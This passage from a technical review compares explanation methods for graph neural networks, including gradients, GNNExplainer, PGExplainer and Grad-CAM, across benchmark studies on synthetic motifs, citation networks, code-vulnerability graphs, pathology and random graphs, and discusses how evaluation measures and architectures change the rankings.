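The scores depend heavily on the network's architecture. GCN and Set2Set differ mainly in how they combine the nodes at the end, yet edge gradients score 0.95 on one and 0.32 on the other. RG-Explainer is nearly perfect on three networks and far worse than guessing on Set2Set. SubgraphX is the steadiest method, scoring between 0.65 and 0.90 on all six networks that learned the task.

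The overall ranking for graph classification shows the same pattern. Edge gradients had the best single result for plausibility and integrated gradients on edges had the best for fidelity, both on GraphConv, but SubgraphX had the best average rank on both measures. These ranks count only the class each method explained best, so methods that work for one class and fail for another rank higher than they should.

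GIN was the hardest network to explain on three of the four graph-classification datasets, and GCN was the easiest overall. Longa and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers developed and tested most explainers on GCN. If so, tests that use only GCN overstate how well these methods work on other networks.

### Explaining the label of one node

To test explanations for single nodes, Longa and colleagues used the graph with 80 attached houses. For nodes at the base of a house, GNNExplainer's plausibility was far higher than Grad-CAM's on GCN (0.81 against 0.30), but slightly lower on GIN (0.86 against 0.90) and on GraphSAGE, a network that averages the neighbours' features (0.94 against 0.99).

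Grad-CAM looks much better in these results than in those of Kasanishi and colleagues, who found it close to random on a similar graph. One possible reason is that Longa and colleagues did not average the gradient in their version. They also scored nodes rather than edges.

Longa and colleagues conclude that gradient methods and node scores suit this task better than edge scores. But their node-classification tests did not include edge gradients. Every edge-scoring method in those tests was a search or a learned mask, so the results cannot show whether the advantage comes from using gradients or from scoring nodes. Kasanishi and colleagues did test edge gradients, which outperformed GNNExplainer.

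The average ranks for node classification also need some caution. GNNExplainer ranks first for plausibility on Infection, a dataset where a node's label depends on its distance from an infected node. But in the detailed results, all of GNNExplainer's usable scores there are 0.50, the same as guessing.

*BAGEL* includes a test that favours GNNExplainer more clearly. The researchers took papers in Cora and Citeseer, another citation network, that a graph network had misclassified. They linked each one to ten training papers that had its correct label and retrained the network. On Cora, GCN then classified 79 of the 88 papers correctly. The new links probably caused the change, so a good explanation should contain them.

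| Share of added links found among the top 20 nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 84% | 88% | 94% | 92% |
| Gradient | 46% | 58% | 8% | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 32% | 49% | 4% | 46% |

A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. This test is more convincing than one with a planted motif, because the network's answer changed after the researchers added the links. But the gradients are again taken with respect to node features. The added links matter because they let messages through, so edge gradients might have found them too.

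A second test in *BAGEL* keeps the features that an explanation selects, replaces the rest with random values from the dataset, and measures how often the predicted label stays the same. On Cora with GCN, the label stayed the same 71% of the time with GNNExplainer, 45% with integrated gradients, and 15% with the plain gradient, which was the same rate as for an explanation that selected nothing.

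On all twelve combinations of citation dataset and network, the plain gradient scored within two percentage points of the empty explanation. This may reflect the size of the gradient scores more than their order. The test mixes original and random values in proportion to each score, so if the gradients are tiny, it replaces almost all the original values with random ones even when the ranking is right. GNNExplainer's weights always lie between 0 and 1, which suits the test.

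The result also depends on the data. With GCN on the MUTAG molecules, GNNExplainer preserved the label 73% of the time and Grad-CAM 38%. On a set of proteins, the figures were 38% for GNNExplainer and 93% for Grad-CAM. Each comparison used only 50 graphs.

### The measure can reverse the order

In another of Longa and colleagues' datasets, each graph contains a house, a grid, or both, and the network has to tell graphs with one shape from graphs with both. The table compares two explainers on the same GCN. Fidelity in the table combines the effects of removing the explanation and of keeping only the explanation, as in Amara and colleagues' characterization score.

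| Graphs | Plausibility: Grad-CAM | Plausibility: PGExplainer | Fidelity: Grad-CAM | Fidelity: PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both shapes | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| With one shape | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Grad-CAM's explanations are more plausible for both classes, but PGExplainer's have higher fidelity when both shapes are present. When only one shape is present, both methods find it but have low fidelity, probably because the network detects the two shapes together and predicts "one shape" by default. If so, the evidence for "one shape" is the absence of the second shape, which no subgraph can show.

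Fidelity can also be misleading. In a dataset where the network has to count attached stars, Longa and colleagues ran every trained network on the correct explanations alone, which were one, two, three or four separate stars. Every network put all of these graphs in the class with three or four stars. A perfect explanation of a graph with one star would therefore fail a fidelity test that keeps only the explanation.

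*BAGEL* reports that gradient methods clearly beat GNNExplainer at explaining a GCN that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each review is a graph with words as nodes and edges between words that occur close together. Keeping only the words that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.02 on average, and removing them lowered it by 0.39. Keeping only GNNExplainer's top words lowered it by 0.56, and removing them raised it by 0.01, so those words were neither sufficient nor necessary for the prediction. The researchers point out that GNNExplainer had learned its node and feature scores together, while this test used only the node scores. With GIN instead of GCN, the two methods were about equal.

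People had marked the passages that showed each review's sentiment, so *BAGEL* could also measure plausibility. Grad-CAM had the best area under the precision-recall curve, 0.67, against 0.43 to 0.46 for GNNExplainer. But it scored exactly 0.67 on all four networks, which is suspicious. About a third of the words were marked, and a map that gave every word the same score would get about $(1+0.33)/2 = 0.66$ if the curve is drawn as a straight line between its end points. Grad-CAM's F1 score, which requires a cutoff, was only 0.34 or 0.35, among the lowest in the test. Its maps may therefore have been almost uniform, in which case the 0.67 is not evidence that it found the right words.

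### Security flaws in program code

Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, compared nine general explainers with three designed for graphs, using networks that look for security flaws in code. Each graph's nodes are parts of a program, such as statements and variables, and its edges show the program's syntax, the order in which statements run, and how data moves between them. As in Longa and colleagues' study, all methods ended up with node scores.

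Devign, ReVeal and Vulas are the three combinations of network and dataset. The main measure is the area under the curve of lost accuracy (lost F1 score for Devign) as the highest-scoring nodes are removed, from 1% to 75% of the graph. Higher values are better.

| Method | Devign | ReVeal | Vulas | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.09–0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.08–0.16 |
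| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.5–2.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 4.0–8.9 |
| PGExplainer, after training | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.2–47 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 19–33 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 | – |

Ganz and colleagues conclude that the methods designed for graphs are inferior on this measure. A general method did best on each network, but a different one each time, and GNNExplainer beat both CAM and integrated gradients on Vulas. These results are therefore little help in choosing a method in advance.

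The random row gives reason to doubt two of the three columns. The Devign network was right only 56% of the time, so there was little to explain. On ReVeal, random scores beat every method in the table except CAM. Eight of the twelve methods had the same score there, 0.10, and the same score for robustness to missing edges. These eight spread importance over nearly all the nodes, so their rankings may have been close to arbitrary.

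Ganz and colleagues nevertheless recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating flaws. These methods usually concentrate on fewer nodes and give more weight to edges that carry data or control the order of execution. On Vulas, SmoothGrad gave high scores only to syntax edges, which experts would not expect to reveal a flaw. The graph methods' explanations are therefore more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the networks learned accidental patterns in the datasets, and a faithful explanation of such a network should look wrong to an expert.

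Gradient methods can also give a useful subgraph. For a known flaw in OpenFire, a chat server, the 10% of nodes that SmoothGrad ranked highest traced a path from the incoming web request, through the host name it supplied, to an `if` statement where the program should have checked that name.

The differences in speed are clearer than those in accuracy. Grad-CAM was 32 to 111 times as fast as GNNExplainer, depending on the network. Even after training, PGExplainer took 47 seconds per graph on ReVeal, compared with 0.02 seconds per molecule in Yuan and colleagues' test. Ganz and colleagues link this slowness to the size of ReVeal's graphs, which typically have 333 nodes and 1,132 edges.

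### When GNNExplainer follows the sign of the gradient

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why gradients and learned masks often agree. It starts with a network that has one linear layer and sums the contributions of a node's neighbours. A sigmoid then turns the sum into the probability of the predicted class.

Suppose three neighbours contribute 3, 1 and −2, giving a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Removing the third neighbour raises the sum to 4 and the probability to 0.98, while removing either of the others lowers both. The subgraph that gives the highest probability therefore keeps exactly the edges with positive contributions, which are also the edges with positive gradients. He et al. prove this for all networks of this kind. For these networks, GNNExplainer's objective without its penalties selects the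 same edges as the sign of the gradient.

In deeper networks, an edge's gradient can change as its weight $\omega_{ij}$ changes. He and colleagues show that the rule still holds for an edge if the sign stays the same over the whole range:

$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}} > 0 \ \text{ for all } \omega_{ij}\in[0,1] \;\Rightarrow\; \text{best weight } 1, \qquad \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}} < 0 \ \text{ for all } \omega_{ij}\in[0,1] \;\Rightarrow\; \text{best weight } 0$$

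Here $z_v$ is the network's output for node $v$ before the sigmoid. If the output always rises with the weight, the highest weight is best, and if it always falls, the lowest is.

In the steep example of a misleading edge gradient, the gradient is tiny at the full edge but positive at every weight. Its sign correctly indicates that the edge should be kept, even though its size suggests that the edge hardly matters. In the other example, $S(e) = 3e - 2e^2$, the gradient is positive below $e = 0.75$ and negative above it, so the condition fails and the two methods disagree. The sign at $e = 1$ indicates that the edge should be dropped, while gradient descent on a mask without penalties would settle at a weight of 0.75.

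He and colleagues call their condition quite strong but report that it holds surprisingly often in practice. Their experiments on artificial and real datasets also show the behaviour in more complex networks, in tasks with more than two classes, and in graph classification. However, the theory covers only the main objective, and GNNExplainer's size penalty can still remove an edge with a small positive gradient.

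The result also explains a weakness of GNNExplainer. An edge that counts against the prediction gets a weight near zero, and so does an irrelevant edge once the size penalty applies. The mask therefore does not distinguish them, but a signed gradient does. GNNExplainer can find the negative evidence if asked to explain the other class, as He and colleagues point out.

Their second result concerns giving an edge a separate weight in each layer. For a linear network, the gradient for an edge in one layer then equals the fall in the output when that edge is removed from that layer. The chain a–b–c from earlier, where a and c start with 1, b starts with 0 and two layers give a score of 10, shows why. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the edge a–b in the two layers, the score is

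$$5 + 2w_1 + 2w_2 + w_1w_2$$

At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the gradient for each weight is 3, and setting either one to zero lowers the score by exactly 3. With a single weight $w$ for both layers, the score is $5 + 4w + w^2$. At $w = 1$ its gradient is 6, but removing the edge lowers the score by only 5. These differ because the edge interacts with itself across layers, which produces the $w^2$ term.

For linear networks, one backward pass can therefore replace a search that removes the edges of a layer one by one. With ReLU, the two no longer match exactly, because removing an edge can switch other units on or off, and a unit that is off passes back no gradient.

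### Node scores against edge scores

If GNNExplainer often follows the sign of the edge gradients, part of its apparent advantage over gradient methods must come from something else, most likely from what each method scores. Most comparisons set GNNExplainer's edge scores against gradients of node features, so they change both the method and what is being scored.

Longa and colleagues' results allow a comparison between scoring nodes and scoring edges with the same gradient method. On the Grid dataset, edge gradients beat node gradients in every such comparison, for both plain and integrated gradients, even though the edge scores first had to be converted to node scores. On graphs with both a house and a grid, the plain gradient on GCN scored 0.14 when computed for nodes and 0.84 when computed for edges. The nodes in these datasets have no informative features, so the network can use only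 the connections between them.

When features matter, node scores can instead beat edge scores. In a dataset where the class depends on the colour of a house, the plain gradient on GCN scored 0.80 for nodes and 0.35 for edges on graphs with a green house. Edge scores help when the network relies on structure, but this result shows that they are not better in general.

Comparing only methods that score edges gives a fairer test of gradients against learned masks. On Grid, the plain edge gradient beats both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on GCN, but both beat it on Set2Set. The same reversal occurs on graphs with a house and a grid. Even when all the methods score edges, which method does best depends on the architecture, and the methods designed for graphs have no general advantage.

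*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* removes the mismatch in the other direction, by using a version of GNNExplainer that masks nodes instead of edges. It compares this version with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a form of LRP on graphs of breast tissue, where each node is a cell nucleus and edges connect nearby nuclei. Node scores are the natural choice here because nuclei mean more to a pathologist than edges based on distance.

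The study rejects fidelity as a measure because GNNExplainer optimises much the same thing. It uses concepts familiar to pathologists, such as nucleus shape, measured by perimeter, roughness, eccentricity and circularity. For each explainer, it takes the most important nuclei in every tissue sample and compares the distributions of these attributes across cancer subtypes. The score is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the values in one distribution would have to shift to match the other. The study repeats this with different numbers of nuclei and gives more weight to concepts that pathologists consider relevant to telling the subtypes apart.

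An explainer scores well on this measure if the nuclei it selects differ between cancer types in ways a pathologist would expect. The measure is useful for deciding which explanations to show doctors, but it only measures plausibility, because an explainer could score well by picking textbook examples of each subtype even if the network relied on other nuclei.

### Random baselines and repeated training

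The code study shows how much a random baseline can change how we interpret a result. He and colleagues also cite earlier work in which explainers struggled to beat randomly chosen edges on some datasets. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a benchmark of twelve graph learning methods on 25 datasets. The methods range from early ones that use only the graph's connections to recent graph foundation models. One of the benchmark's five tests measures whether the parts of a graph that an attribution selects support the prediction better than random parts do.

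This test complements the other studies by varying the model rather than the explainer. Across all five tests, Guo and colleagues find that reliability depends on how a model's design interacts with each stress, and that foundation models do well on some tests but are not broadly better. An explainer that works on GCN therefore needs testing again on a newer model.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, examined how stable GNNExplainer's results are. They trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks to tell apart two kinds of 300-node random graph. In one kind, the links are spread at random, and in the other, a few nodes have far more links than the rest. Each node's features included its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links, and how densely its neighbours are linked to each other.

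They also used randomised copies of four real networks, including airport connections and protein interactions. The first kind of copy kept only the number of nodes and links, the second also kept each node's number of links, and the third kept all of this plus how often nodes with given numbers of links are joined. Theory then predicts which features should separate the classes. For example, each node keeps its original number of links in the second and third kinds, so that feature alone cannot tell them apart.

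The networks reached perfect accuracy, but GNNExplainer's ranking of the features varied substantially with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the hidden features and the random seed. The rankings also often disagreed with theory. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer is not a reliable basis for general claims about how graph networks make predictions.

Part of this variation may come from real differences between the trained networks. A few highly connected nodes affect several of the features at once, so two networks could classify the same graphs perfectly while relying on different features, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Running GNNExplainer several times on one trained network would show how much the explanations vary because of instability in the explainer itself.

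Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov chose GNNExplainer because, in their view, other explainers for graph networks score only subgraphs. But gradients can also score node features, as they do in *BAGEL*. The study did not test a gradient method on the same networks, so it gives a reason to distrust a single GNNExplainer result, but not to expect a gradient method to be more stable.
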